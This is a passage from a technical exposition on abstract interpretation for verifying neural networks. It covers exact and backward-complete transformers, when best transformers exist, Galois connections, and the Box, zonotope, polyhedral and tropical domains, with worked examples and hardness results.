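For Box, the affine layer is the usual obstacle to exactness. Giacobazzi and Ranzato (1997), in *Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, study the addition of two separate sets of integers, where every member of one set is added to every member of the other. An analysis that records only signs represents {−3, −1} as negative and {4, 7} as positive, so it cannot determine the sign of their sum, even though the actual sums, 1, 3, 4 and 6, are all positive. Giacobazzi and Ranzato show that the smallest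 extension of the sign domain that makes addition backward-complete is the domain of integer intervals.

Intervals work here because the two sets are independent. Neurons in the same layer usually depend on the same inputs, so their values are linked, as in S = {(0, 0), (1, 1)}. When an affine layer combines linked neurons, the resulting intervals can be too wide, even though interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each weighted sum over a box.

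#### Where the two notions came from

According to *Sound up-to techniques and Complete abstract domains* (2018), Cousot and Cousot used the backward condition in 1979 as a convenient way to prove that an analysis raises no false alarms. Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari developed the general theory in *Making abstract interpretations complete* (2000). They showed that, for a given operation, completeness depends only on the domain, and described how to reach it by adding or removing as few shapes as possible. Their paper is the usual reference for what later authors call backward completeness. The forward version came a year later in Giacobazzi and Quintarelli's *Incompleteness, Counterexamples and Refinements in Abstract Model-Checking* (2001), which treated the two as dual forms.

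The word "complete" is therefore ambiguous on its own. Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari use it for the backward condition, while Singh and colleagues use it for exactness in their monograph.

### Two ways to model a layer

Whether a transformer is exact also depends on whether the concrete transformer keeps the old neurons. A layer can be read as a map, which replaces the old neurons with new ones, or as an assignment, which adds the new neurons and keeps the old ones, as a program does when it executes y := max(0, x) and leaves x in memory.

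In the map reading, Box has an exact ReLU transformer for any number of neurons. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Since the coordinates of a box vary independently, the image of the whole box is the box formed by these intervals.

In the assignment reading, the result for one neuron is a set of pairs (x, max(0, x)). For x in [−1, 1], this set is a bent line from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) to (1, 1). The smallest box around it is [−1, 1] × [0, 1], which contains the impossible pair x = −1, y = 1. No box equals the bent line, so Box has no exact transformer. Box can be inexact even without a bend. For x in [1, 2], the ReLU copies its input, and the result is a diagonal segment, which isn't a box either. Apart from single-point inputs, Box is exact here only if x is never positive, because y is then always 0.

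Backward completeness depends less on which reading is used. Box has a backward-complete transformer for ReLU in both readings, because the smallest box around the pairs (x, max(0, x)) depends only on the lowest and highest values of x.

Exactness is harder to achieve in the assignment reading than in the map reading. Applying the assignment reading and then discarding the old neurons gives the map reading, so a domain that is exact in the assignment reading and can discard neurons exactly is also exact in the map reading. Box is a counterexample to the converse. DeepPoly naturally uses the assignment reading because its linear bounds express each neuron in terms of earlier ones, which must remain available.

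In the monograph, Singh and colleagues write that Box is complete, by which they mean exact, for the assignment y := max(0, x) when the network has only two neurons, but not when it has more. Their concrete transformer follows the assignment reading, since the result of x₆ := max(0, x₄) in their example still contains x₄. With two neurons x and y, this reading gives the bent line above, so Box is not exact even in that case.

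Under the map reading, the two-neuron claim is true because the interval for x becomes the correct interval for y. But Box is then also exact for more than two neurons, which contradicts the second half of the remark, so neither reading supports the whole remark.

### Exactness depends on both the domain and the operation

Adding shapes to a domain lets it represent more images, but it can destroy exactness because the domain must also represent the images of the new shapes. Every box is a zonotope, yet in the map reading Box is exact for ReLU and the zonotope domain is not. The tilted square in the example network is a zonotope, but its image under the ReLU layer isn't convex, so no zonotope can represent it exactly.

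Exactness alone does not make an analysis useful. A domain whose elements are single points has an exact transformer for every function, because a function maps one point to one point, but an analysis in this domain only runs the network on one input. Backward completeness is also not enough by itself. A domain whose only element is the whole space is backward complete, because enclosing a set before or after an operation gives the same uninformative result.

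#### A domain that is exact for ReLU

Goubault, Palumby and colleagues (2021), in *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra*, use a domain that fits ReLU particularly well. Tropical arithmetic replaces addition with the maximum and multiplication with ordinary addition. A bounded tropical polyhedron with extreme points v₁, …, vₖ consists of the points

max(λ₁ + v₁, …, λₖ + vₖ), where the largest λᵢ is 0.

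Each λᵢ is a number that we add to every coordinate of vᵢ, and the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. Ordinary convex polytopes have a similar description, with weighted averages in place of these maxima.

To apply ReLU to such a set, it is enough to apply it to the extreme points. For any one coordinate, ReLU gives

max(0, λ₁ + v₁, …, λₖ + vₖ).

Since the largest λᵢ is 0, we can replace the 0 in this expression with λ₁, …, λₖ. Pairing each λᵢ with λᵢ + vᵢ then turns it into

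max(λ₁ + max(0, v₁), …, λₖ + max(0, vₖ)).

This is the same tropical combination with ReLU applied to each extreme point, so the image is a tropical polyhedron and the transformer is exact.

The result also holds in the assignment reading, where it fails for Box. For example, the tropical polyhedron with extreme points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) is exactly the graph of y = ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1].

Affine layers are the difficult part because tropical arithmetic uses ordinary addition as its multiplication. An ordinary affine map is therefore generally not tropically affine, and the image of a tropical polyhedron under it need not be a tropical polyhedron. Goubault and colleagues first enclose the effect of an affine layer in a zone, which bounds individual neurons and the differences between pairs of neurons. They then convert the zone into a tropical polyhedron without losing precision.

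Their main example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1]. The affine layer computes h₁ = x₁ − x₂ − 1 and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 1, and a ReLU layer then gives y₁ and y₂. The true set of pairs (h₁, h₂) is a tilted square of area 8. The best zone has the constraints

−3 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1,  −1 ≤ h₂ ≤ 3,  −4 ≤ h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0,

and its area is 12. What it lacks is the bound on the sum, −2 ≤ h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which a zone cannot express.

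As a tropical polyhedron, this zone has the extreme points (−3, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 3). Applying ReLU to them gives (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). The new shape has area 2.5 and the true output set has area 1, so the ratio of the two areas has risen from 1.5 to 2.5 even though the ReLU step was exact. The ratio rises because ReLU flattens most of the true square onto an axis, while a larger share of the spurious region keeps its area. An exact transformer adds no spurious points, but it can increase the proportion of the shape that comes from spurious points added by earlier layers.

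The analysis still proves that y₂ ≥ y₁ for every input. Splitting the range of x₁ in half reduces the ratio to 1.5, and further splitting reduces it to 1.25.

Goubault and colleagues also give a property that favours non-convex shapes, namely that y₁ ≤ 0.5 whenever x₁ lies in [−0.25, 0.25]. The true set of pairs (x₁, y₁) satisfies it, and the tropical analysis represents this set exactly. Any convex set that contains these pairs must include the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). At x₁ = 0.25 the triangle reaches y₁ = 0.625, so a convex analysis of the full input square can't prove the property. The verifier can easily avoid this problem by starting with x₁ in [−0.25, 0.25], where even Box bounds y₁ by 0.25.

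Zonotopes are exact for affine layers, because an affine combination of affine expressions in the noise symbols is also an affine expression in those symbols. They are not exact for ReLU.

#### Adding shapes until the domain is exact

If a domain isn't exact for an operation, we can try adding the missing images. Ranzato and Tapparo prove that every domain in their framework has a least refined extension that is exact for a given operation. *An efficient simulation algorithm based on abstract interpretation* (2007) states the result for a set of operations at once. Both works require domains to be closed under intersection.

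This extension can be very large. If we start with boxes and require exactness on every affine map, we need all rotated boxes. Their intersections include every convex polytope, since we can place a large rotated box against each face of the polytope. Infinite intersections also give discs and other curved convex sets, which no finite list of linear inequalities describes. Even this family isn't exact for ReLU, because ReLU can make a convex set non-convex.

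Finite unions of convex polytopes are exact for both affine and ReLU layers. An affine map sends each polytope to another polytope. A ReLU on one neuron splits a polytope into at most two parts, one where the neuron is positive and one where it is negative, and acts as an affine map on each. But each unstable ReLU can double the number of polytopes.

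## Best transformers and when they exist

Box has no exact transformer for the first affine layer of the example network, because that layer produces a tilted square. The smallest box containing the square is the tightest result a sound Box transformer can return.

Let f be an operation with concrete transformer T_f. An abstract transformer F# for f is best, or optimal, if it is sound and

γ(F#(a)) ⊆ γ(G#(a)) for every sound abstract transformer G# for f and every element a of the domain.

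A transformer is best only in comparison with others in the same domain, so the best Box transformer may well return a larger shape than a mediocre zonotope transformer.

Every exact transformer is best, because if F# is exact, then γ(F#(a)) equals T_f(γ(a)), and the output of any sound G# must include that set. Every best transformer is sound by definition. Neither implication can be reversed. For the affine layer above, the rule that returns the smallest box around the image is best but not exact. A rule that widens every interval of that box by 1 at both ends is sound but not best.

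When an operation has an exact transformer, its transformers are best if and only if they are exact. A best output must lie inside the exact output and contain every true result, so the two sets are equal. Optimality is therefore a separate question from exactness only for operations without an exact transformer.

### A criterion for existence

A best transformer has to give the smallest output for every input element. It might seem that one rule could be tightest on narrow intervals and another on wide ones, leaving no overall winner. But a transformer may use a different formula for each element, so we can combine the two rules into one. Existence is therefore a question about one element at a time:

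A best transformer for f exists if and only if, for each a, the representable sets that contain T_f(γ(a)) have a least member.

The least member is the one contained in all the others. To prove the criterion, first suppose that there is a least member for each a, and let F#(a) be a description of it. Then F# is sound. For any sound G#, the set γ(G#(a)) is representable and contains T_f(γ(a)), so it contains the least such set, which is γ(F#(a)).

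For the other direction, suppose that F# is best, and let γ(b) be any representable set that contains T_f(γ(a)). Let G# be the rule that returns b for a and agrees with F# everywhere else. G# is sound, so γ(F#(a)) ⊆ γ(b). Since b was arbitrary, γ(F#(a)) is the least such set.

The second half of the proof depends on being able to change a rule at a single element. If we consider only some rules, such as those that follow one fixed linear formula, the best of them may not be best in the sense defined here.

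### Galois connections

In some domains every set S of points has a least enclosure, whether or not S is the image of a representable set. As in the definition of backward completeness, let α(S) be a description of that enclosure, and write a ⊑ b when γ(a) ⊆ γ(b). Then

S ⊆ γ(a) if and only if α(S) ⊑ a, for every set S and every element a.

Two functions α and γ that satisfy this condition form a Galois connection, which means the elements enclosing S are exactly those at or above α(S).

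A Galois connection gives a formula for the best transformer. Soundness of G# at a means that T_f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(G#(a)). By the condition above, this is the same as α(T_f(γ(a))) ⊑ G#(a). Every sound output therefore lies at or above α(T_f(γ(a))), and the smallest sound choice is

F#(a) = α(T_f(γ(a))), or α ∘ T_f ∘ γ for short.

The formula turns the description into a set of points, applies the operation to every point, and encloses the results. For a single ReLU in Box, the description [l, u] becomes the set of reals from l to u, then the set of reals from max(0, l) to max(0, u), and finally the description [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

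These steps define the best transformer but don't give an algorithm for computing it. The set γ(a) is usually infinite, and Miné warns that none of the three functions is likely to be computable. Somebody has to find a rule that works on descriptions and prove that it gives the same result. A solver can sometimes do this. *Analyzing the Analyzers* (2026) describes symbolic abstraction, which takes a logical formula for the effect of an operation and finds the strongest consequence that the domain can express. In Box, this means finding the smallest and largest values the formula allows for each neuron.

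A Galois connection requires every set to have a least enclosure in the domain. If the domain can represent the whole space, this holds exactly when the intersection of any family of representable sets, finite or infinite, is also representable.

- Suppose all such intersections are representable. Then the intersection of all representable sets that contain S is the least enclosure of S.
- Suppose every set has a least enclosure. Let I be an intersection of representable sets, and let L be its least enclosure. Each set in the family encloses I, so L lies inside all of them and hence inside I. Since L also contains I, the two are equal, and I is representable.

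Box satisfies the condition if it allows infinite endpoints and has an element for the empty set, because intersecting boxes means intersecting their intervals for each neuron. Box then has a best transformer for every operation.

### Least and minimal enclosures

An enclosure of S is minimal if no strictly smaller representable set contains S. A least enclosure is always minimal, but some sets have several minimal enclosures and no least one, and others have no minimal enclosure.

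Miné gives the example of a sign domain with four elements, which stand for the numbers ≥ 0, the numbers ≤ 0, all numbers and no numbers. The set {0} lies inside both "≥ 0" and "≤ 0". Both enclosures are minimal, and neither contains the other, so {0} has no least enclosure.

This domain has no best transformer for ReLU. ReLU maps every number ≤ 0 to 0, so for the input "≤ 0" a transformer could soundly return either "≥ 0" or "≤ 0", and which is more useful depends on the rest of the analysis. Combining the two answers inside the domain would be unsound, because the only element below both is the empty one. Adding a fifth element for {0} solves the problem, since the domain can then represent every intersection of its elements.

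There can also be infinitely many minimal enclosures. This happens in a domain that describes a layer by a centre and a single radius shared by all neurons, so that its shapes in the plane are axis-aligned squares. The map (x, y) ↦ (2x, y) sends the square [0, 1] × [0, 1] to the rectangle [0, 2] × [0, 1]. For every s from −1 to 0, the square [0, 2] × [s, s + 2] is a minimal enclosure of this rectangle, and none of them is least.

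Zonotopes present a similar choice. *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (2009) compares two zonotopes that enclose the same pair of smaller ones, and neither lies below the other in the paper's ordering. The first gives the smallest possible intervals for x and y separately but allows y − x to reach 2, while the second keeps y − x at or below 1.

A disc has no minimal enclosure among convex polyhedra, the shapes that finitely many linear inequalities can describe. Any polygon around a disc has corners outside the disc, and cutting off a corner with a straight line can give a smaller polygon that still contains the disc. Regular polygons with 4, 8 and 16 sides around a disc of radius 1 have areas of about 4, 3.31 and 3.18. Adding more sides brings the area closer to the disc's area, π, without reaching it.

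The condition for a Galois connection has to cover infinite families because a finite intersection of convex polyhedra is always a convex polyhedron, but an infinite one can be a disc. The same problem occurs with sigmoid. The curve y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is concave between x = 0 and x = 2, so the smallest convex set containing that stretch has a curved edge. Convex polyhedra therefore have no best transformer for sigmoid in the assignment reading.

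### Convex polyhedra and ReLU

Convex polyhedra have no Galois connection, because some sets, such as a disc, have no smallest enclosing polyhedron. A best transformer for ReLU needs smallest enclosing polyhedra only for the sets that ReLU produces from polyhedra, and ReLU never produces a disc from a polyhedron.

Let P be a bounded polyhedron, and take a ReLU layer with k unstable neurons. As with unions of polytopes, the image consists of at most 2^k polyhedra. Its convex hull is the convex hull of all their corners, which is again a polyhedron. Any convex set that contains the image must contain its hull, so the hull is the least enclosure. (If P is unbounded, the hull may lack some of its boundary points, and adding them gives the least polyhedron.)

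In the example network, the ReLU layer produces a triangle with a short segment on each side. This set has area 0.25. Its convex hull is the triangle with corners (0.1, 0), (1.3, 0) and (0.7, 0.5), which has area 0.3. The best polyhedral transformer returns this hull, so the transformer is not exact. The smallest box around the same set has area 0.6.

The spurious area does not make the property harder to prove here. The difference o₀ − o₁ equals 1.5 − x₅ + 2x₆, which takes the values 1.4, 0.2 and 1.8 at the three corners. Its range over the triangle is therefore [0.2, 1.8]. This is also its true range, because an affine function has the same maximum and minimum on a set as on the set's convex hull.

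Polyhedra also have exact transformers for affine layers, which makes them an excellent choice for precision. However, Singh and colleagues state in their monograph that the best ReLU transformer takes exponential time, which makes the domain impractical for larger networks. With 30 unstable neurons, the construction above may have to handle more than a billion pieces.

### The argument from intersections

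The monograph also gives a short argument that zonotopes have no best transformer for an unstable ReLU. Singh and colleagues reason that if a best transformer existed, it could be constructed by intersecting the outputs of all the others, but zonotopes are not closed under intersection. They draw the same conclusion for DeepPoly.

If a domain is closed under arbitrary intersections, intersecting all sound outputs gives a best transformer, but it does not follow that a domain without this closure property has no best transformer.

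A domain can have best transformers for some layers without being closed under intersection. Zonotopes, for example, have an exact transformer for every affine layer, and an exact transformer is best. But the intersection of two zonotopes may not be a zonotope. The square [0, 1] × [0, 1] and the tilted square |x − 1| + |y − 1| ≤ 1 are both zonotopes. Their intersection is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which is not a zonotope because it has no centre of symmetry.

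Gu and colleagues also argue that there is generally no single best transformer because domains contain many incomparable abstractions. Incomparability alone doesn't rule out a best transformer either. Suppose the true result of an operation is [0, 2], and two sound Box rules return [−1, 2] and [0, 3]. Neither interval contains the other, but a rule that returns [0, 2] improves on both.

To repair the argument, fix an element a. Let R be the true image T_f(γ(a)), and let I be the intersection of the outputs that all sound transformers give for a. A best transformer's output must contain R, because it is sound, and must lie inside I, because it is best. The missing premise is therefore:

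For some element a, no representable set S satisfies R ⊆ S ⊆ I.

The conclusion follows from this premise. The premise is also necessary, because if a suitable S exists for every a, then a rule that returns S is sound and its output lies inside the output of every other sound rule, so the rule is best. For an affine layer on zonotopes, R is a zonotope, so we can take S = R.

Two sound outputs can be enough to prove that no best transformer exists. In the shared-radius domain, [0, 2] × [−1, 1] and [0, 2] × [0, 2] are both sound outputs for the map (x, y) ↦ (2x, y) on the unit square. A best output would have to contain the true image and lie inside both squares. Their intersection, [0, 2] × [0, 1], is the image itself, which is not a square, so there is no best transformer. For an unstable ReLU, whether a best transformer exists depends on which shapes the domain can fit around the ReLU's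 image, so zonotopes and DeepPoly need separate proofs.

The original argument does work when the operation is itself an intersection. Suppose the intersection R of two zonotopes is not a zonotope. Both zonotopes enclose R, so a least enclosing zonotope would have to lie inside both and therefore equal R, which contradicts the assumption that R is not a zonotope. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010) describes this as a known drawback of zonotopes when analyzing programs with tests, where a condition such as y ≥ 0 keeps only some of the points.

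One remedy is to store constraints on the noise symbols alongside the affine expressions. On a small program whose true output range is [0, 3], intervals, polyhedra and ordinary zonotopes all gave [0, 102] or worse, while zonotopes with interval constraints gave [0, 9.72].

### Best transformers need not compose

Composing sound transformers gives a sound transformer, and composing exact ones gives an exact one, but composing two best transformers may not give a best one. Miné shows this with intervals of integers. The first operation doubles a number, and the second keeps only numbers that are at most 1. Starting from [0, 1], the best transformer for doubling returns [0, 2], which includes the spurious value 1, so the best transformer for the second operation returns [0, 1]. Doubling 0 and 1 gives only 0 and 2, and the second operation keeps only 0, so the best transformer for the combined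 operation returns [0, 0].

The same thing happens in a network that copies its input x into two neurons and subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] Box returns [−1, 1] because it loses the relation between the copies. Its rule for copying is best and its rule for subtraction is exact, yet the combined result is wider than the best one, [0, 0].

In a domain with a Galois connection, we can locate the loss by writing out both analyses:

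- Layer by layer: α ∘ T₂ ∘ γ ∘ α ∘ T₁ ∘ γ
- Both layers together: α ∘ T₂ ∘ T₁ ∘ γ

The layer-by-layer analysis applies an extra γ ∘ α between the layers. This step encloses the intermediate results in a shape and passes on the whole shape, including its spurious points. In the copying network, it replaces the diagonal segment of equal pairs with the full unit square, but the error becomes visible only after the subtraction. If the second layer's transformer is backward-complete, the extra step does not make the final result less precise.

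The extra step also does no harm if the first transformer is exact. Let F₁# be exact for T₁, let F₂# be best for T₂, and write b = F₁#(a). By the existence criterion, γ(F₂#(b)) is the least representable set that contains T₂(γ(b)). Exactness of F₁# gives

T₂(γ(b)) = T₂(T₁(γ(a))).

So γ(F₂#(F₁#(a))) is the least representable set that contains the results of both operations, which makes the composition best.

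This proof does not use α, so it also applies to convex polyhedra, where the exact affine transformer followed by the best ReLU transformer is best for the two layers together. The order matters, because the copying network applies a best transformer before an exact one and the composition is not best.

Composing the Box transformers for x₅ := max(0, x₃) and x₆ := max(0, x₄) gives a best transformer. A box lets x₃ and x₄ vary independently, and each endpoint of each output interval occurs for some point in the box, so no smaller output box is possible. Singh and colleagues are therefore wrong to use this pair as an example of best transformers whose composition is not best.

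Two ReLU assignments do provide an example if the domain is convex polyhedra and both read the same neuron. Let x range over [−1, 1], and compute r := max(0, x) and then s := max(0, x), so that r = s in every true result. After the first assignment, the best polyhedral transformer encloses the pairs (x, r) in the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). This triangle contains the spurious point x = 0, r = 0.5. The second assignment sets s = 0 at that point, so the analysis allows r and s to differ by 0.5. A best transformer for both assignments together would keep r = s.

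Precision therefore depends on how finely we divide a computation into steps. Miné notes that larger blocks lose precision in fewer places, but that the number of possible blocks grows combinatorially with their size, so nobody can design a best transformer by hand for each one.

### The best transformer for a whole network

The largest possible block is the whole network. A ReLU network is continuous, so each output has a minimum and a maximum on a bounded input box. The best Box transformer for the network returns these values. For the example network, they are the true output ranges from the corner calculation, which are narrower than the intervals from layer-by-layer Box analysis.

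This transformer exists for every ReLU network, but computing it is NP-hard. If we add the difference o₀ − o₁ as an extra output, its exact lower bound determines whether o₀ > o₁ throughout the input box. Computing the best transformer would therefore also decide local robustness, which is NP-hard. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves the closely related result that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and credits it essentially to Katz and colleagues.

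Approximate bounds are also hard to compute. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for networks whose inputs and output lie in [0, 1], finding output bounds within δ of the true ones is NP-hard for any δ below 1/2. If δ is at least 1/2, the task is trivial, because 1/2 is always within δ of both true bounds.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃", and 3SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them.

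1. Each variable Xᵢ becomes an input xᵢ, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and "not Xᵢ" becomes 1 − xᵢ.
2. Neurons that approximate a step from one value to another check whether each clause has at least one true term. ReLUs can build such a step: max(0, 1 − max(0, −x)) is 0 for x ≤ −1 and 1 for x ≥ 0, and multiplying the input by a large number makes the rise between them steeper.
3. A last step of the same kind checks whether every clause has passed.

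If some truth assignment satisfies the formula, the network's maximum output is above 1/2 + δ. If none does, the maximum is at most 1/2 − δ, even with inputs allowed to take any value between 0 and 1. Estimating the maximum to within δ would therefore distinguish the two cases and solve 3SAT.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) proves that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another, a problem the paper also studies, is coNP-hard, so even checking that one sound output is at least as tight as another can be computationally hard.

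Exact computation is feasible for small networks. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists the regions on which the network is affine and solves a linear program on each, generalising the corner calculation for the example network. For d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, the running time is at most n^(hd) times a polynomial in the size of the problem. This is polynomial for fixed d and h but grows very quickly with either. For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, n^(hd) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. A much better algorithm is unlikely, since Froese and colleagues show that this dependence on d and h is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that 3SAT takes exponential time.

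## The Box domain

Every operation has a best Box transformer because Box has a Galois connection. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) define Box analysis as giving each output neuron the interval from its smallest to its largest value over the input box, which is what the best transformer computes. For affine and ReLU layers, both values have a simple closed form.

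### The transformers for affine and ReLU layers

For an affine layer it helps to describe a box by its centre μ and radius r, so that neuron j ranges from μⱼ − rⱼ to μⱼ + rⱼ. The layer Wx + b then gives the box with

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

To prove that this transformer is best, write each input as xⱼ = μⱼ + rⱼtⱼ, where the tⱼ range independently over [−1, 1]. Output i is then

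μ′ᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼrⱼtⱼ.

The sum reaches its maximum, Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|rⱼ = r′ᵢ, when every tⱼ is 1 or −1 to match the sign of wᵢⱼ. Reversing all the signs gives the minimum, −r′ᵢ. Each output therefore reaches both ends of its interval somewhere in the input box. A sound rule has to include both ends, so it cannot return a shorter interval for any output.

In the example network, the inputs have centre (0.3, 0.4) and radius (0.3, 0.3). The first layer gives centre (0.7, −0.1) and radius (0.6, 0.6), so x₃ lies in [0.1, 1.3] and x₄ in [−0.7, 0.5].

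We can also compute the endpoints directly. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) splits W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻, so the lower bounds are W⁺l + W⁻u + b. This gives the same box. Gowal and colleagues point out that the endpoint form takes four matrix multiplications, while the centre-radius form takes only two. A complete Box analysis takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

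For ReLU, the endpoint form is simpler and maps [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This rule is exact, and therefore best, in the map reading, which the rest of this section uses.

### When an affine layer is exact

When every input interval has positive width, an affine layer maps the input box to a box if and only if each column of W has at most one nonzero entry, so that no input affects more than one output.

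If no input feeds two outputs, each output depends on its own group of inputs, and the groups vary independently. Each output takes every value in its interval because it changes continuously with its inputs. Every combination of output values therefore occurs, so the image is the whole box.

For the other direction, suppose xⱼ feeds both yᵢ and yₖ. If the image were a box, it would equal the best box, so it would contain all of that box's corners.

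- yᵢ reaches its maximum only when xⱼ is at one particular end of its interval.
- yₖ reaches its maximum only when xⱼ is at one end, and its minimum only when xⱼ is at the other.
- So one of the two extreme values of yₖ needs xⱼ at the opposite end from the one that maximises yᵢ.

No input can produce that combination, so the best box has a corner outside the image, and the image is not a box.

The condition on widths is needed because an input of zero width is a constant, which can feed any number of outputs without loss of exactness. But an exact transformer has to be exact on every box, so Box has one for an affine layer only if each column of W has at most one nonzero entry. A layer with a single output always meets this condition, as does average pooling over windows that do not overlap, since each pixel contributes to one average. An ordinary fully connected layer with several outputs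 does not meet it.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, find the source of the same loss by breaking a network into much smaller operations: copying a number, multiplying it by a constant, adding two numbers and applying ReLU. Their rule for copying sends an interval B to B × B, a full square, although the exact result is only its diagonal. The rules for the other operations are exact on boxes, so only copying introduces spurious points.

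In the example, x₂ feeds both x₃ and x₄. The sum x₃ = x₁ + x₂ reaches 1.3 only if x₂ = 0.7, and the difference x₄ = x₁ − x₂ reaches 0.5 only if x₂ = 0.1, so the box's corner (1.3, 0.5) is unreachable. The other three corners are unreachable too, and the true image fills only half of the box's area (0.72 of 1.44).

The proportion can be far smaller with more neurons. The example's weights form a 2 × 2 Hadamard matrix, a square matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular. An n × n Hadamard matrix multiplies volumes by n^(n/2), while the smallest box containing the image of a cube has n^n times the cube's volume. The image therefore fills n^(−n/2) of that box, which is one half for n = 2, one sixteenth for n = 4, and about one part in four billion for n = 16. The interval for each neuron is still as tight as possible.

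### Where the avoidable loss begins

Any Box analysis has to accept the spurious points in the smallest box around a layer's image. It would be worse if they made a later interval wider than that neuron's true range. The first ReLU layer cannot cause this. Let B be the input box, A the first affine layer with best transformer A#, and α(S) the smallest box around a set S. Then

α(ReLU(A(B))) = ReLU#(α(A(B))) = ReLU#(A#(B)).

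The first equality holds because ReLU is backward-complete, and the second because A# is best. The combined transformer for an affine layer followed by ReLU is therefore also best. In the example, it gives the true ranges, [0.1, 1.3] for x₅ and [0, 0.5] for x₆.

The next affine layer has no such guarantee. The box for (x₅, x₆) has centre (0.7, 0.25) and radius (0.6, 0.25), so the last layer gives

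- o₀ = x₅ + x₆ + 0.5, with centre 1.45 and radius 0.85, hence [0.6, 2.3]
- o₁ = 2x₅ − x₆ − 1, with centre 0.15 and radius 1.45, hence [−1.3, 1.6]

The true ranges are [0.6, 1.8] and [−0.8, 1.6], so two of the four bounds are correct and two are off by 0.5.

An affine expression with nonzero weights reaches its maximum over a box at exactly one corner and its minimum at the opposite corner. Each bound is exact if the network can produce the values at its corner, and too loose otherwise.

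| Bound | Corner (x₅, x₆) | Can the network produce it? | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₀ ≥ 0.6 | (0.1, 0) | Yes, from input (0, 0.1) | 0.6 |
| o₀ ≤ 2.3 | (1.3, 0.5) | No | 1.8 |
| o₁ ≥ −1.3 | (0.1, 0.5) | No | −0.8 |
| o₁ ≤ 1.6 | (1.3, 0) | Yes, from input (0.6, 0.7) | 1.6 |

The network can produce the two lower corners because ReLU raises every negative x₄ to zero. Before the ReLU layer, it cannot produce any corner of the box.

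### Folding the comparison into the last layer

Comparing the two output intervals does not prove that o₀ > o₁, because the lower bound of o₀ is 0.6 and the upper bound of o₁ is 1.6. Both bounds are correct, so tightening the other two would not help.

The comparison uses the smallest o₀, which occurs at x₅ = 0.1, and the largest o₁, which occurs at x₅ = 1.3, but x₅ cannot take both values at once. Bounding the merged expression o₀ − o₁ = −x₅ + 2x₆ + 1.5 avoids this problem and proves the property with a lower bound of 0.2, as shown in the discussion of soundness. This bound is the true minimum because it occurs at the corner (1.3, 0), which the network can produce.

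Gowal and colleagues call this step "elision of the last layer". To bound cᵀz, where z = Wx + b is the output and x is the vector of last hidden neurons, they rewrite it as (Wᵀc)ᵀx + cᵀb and bound that instead. This is a single affine function of x, so Box computes its range over the hidden box exactly. With more than two classes, the verifier does this once for each rival class.

The effect is clear if we vary the size of the input square. Let each input change by at most ρ instead of 0.3. The folded analysis gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 2ρ, so it proves the property whenever ρ is below 0.4. At 0.4 the property fails, because the input (0.7, 0.8) makes the two outputs equal. Folded Box analysis therefore gives the right answer at every radius. Comparing the two output intervals works only while 1.2 − 2ρ exceeds 0.4 + 4ρ, which means ρ below about 0.133. (Singh and colleagues suggest that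 Box could prove the property at radius 0.15, but the output intervals are then [0.9, 1.7] and [−0.4, 1.0], which still overlap. It needs the folded comparison.)

Box can fail even with folding, but only because of precision lost in earlier layers. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that a continuous classifier is robust on a box exactly when the best box for these differences contains only values of the right sign. A best transformer for the whole network, including the comparison, would therefore never return "unknown" for a robust network.

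### How finely to cut up a computation

Folding merges two affine steps, W₁ and then W₂, into one. If the input box has radius r, the two analyses give the output radii

- |W₂||W₁|r for one layer at a time
- |W₂W₁|r for both layers together

The second formula never gives a larger result than the first. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of products, one for each neuron in the middle layer, and products of opposite sign partly cancel. The first formula takes absolute values before adding, so nothing cancels. Mao and colleagues prove that the two formulas agree on every box if and only if, for each input and output, the nonzero products along the paths between them all have the same sign.

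In the example, x₅ affects o₀ − o₁ with weight 1 through o₀ and −2 through o₁. Merging the steps adds these weights before taking the size, which gives 1, whereas keeping the steps separate adds their sizes, which gives 3. For x₆, both paths contribute +1, so merging makes no difference. Overall, merging reduces the radius of o₀ − o₁ from 2.3 to 1.1.

The loss can compound if a network has many layers. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example with a recurrent network, which applies the same update at each step of a sequence. The update rotates a state of two numbers by 45 degrees, shrinks it by a factor of about 0.85 and adds an input of size at most ε/2 to each number. The true state never moves further than about 4.7ε from zero. Box analysis encloses each rotated box in a larger upright one, and this enlargement, which numerical analysts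 call the wrapping effect, outweighs the shrinking. After t steps the box's radius is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which exceeds 22,000ε at t = 50, although every step uses the best transformer.

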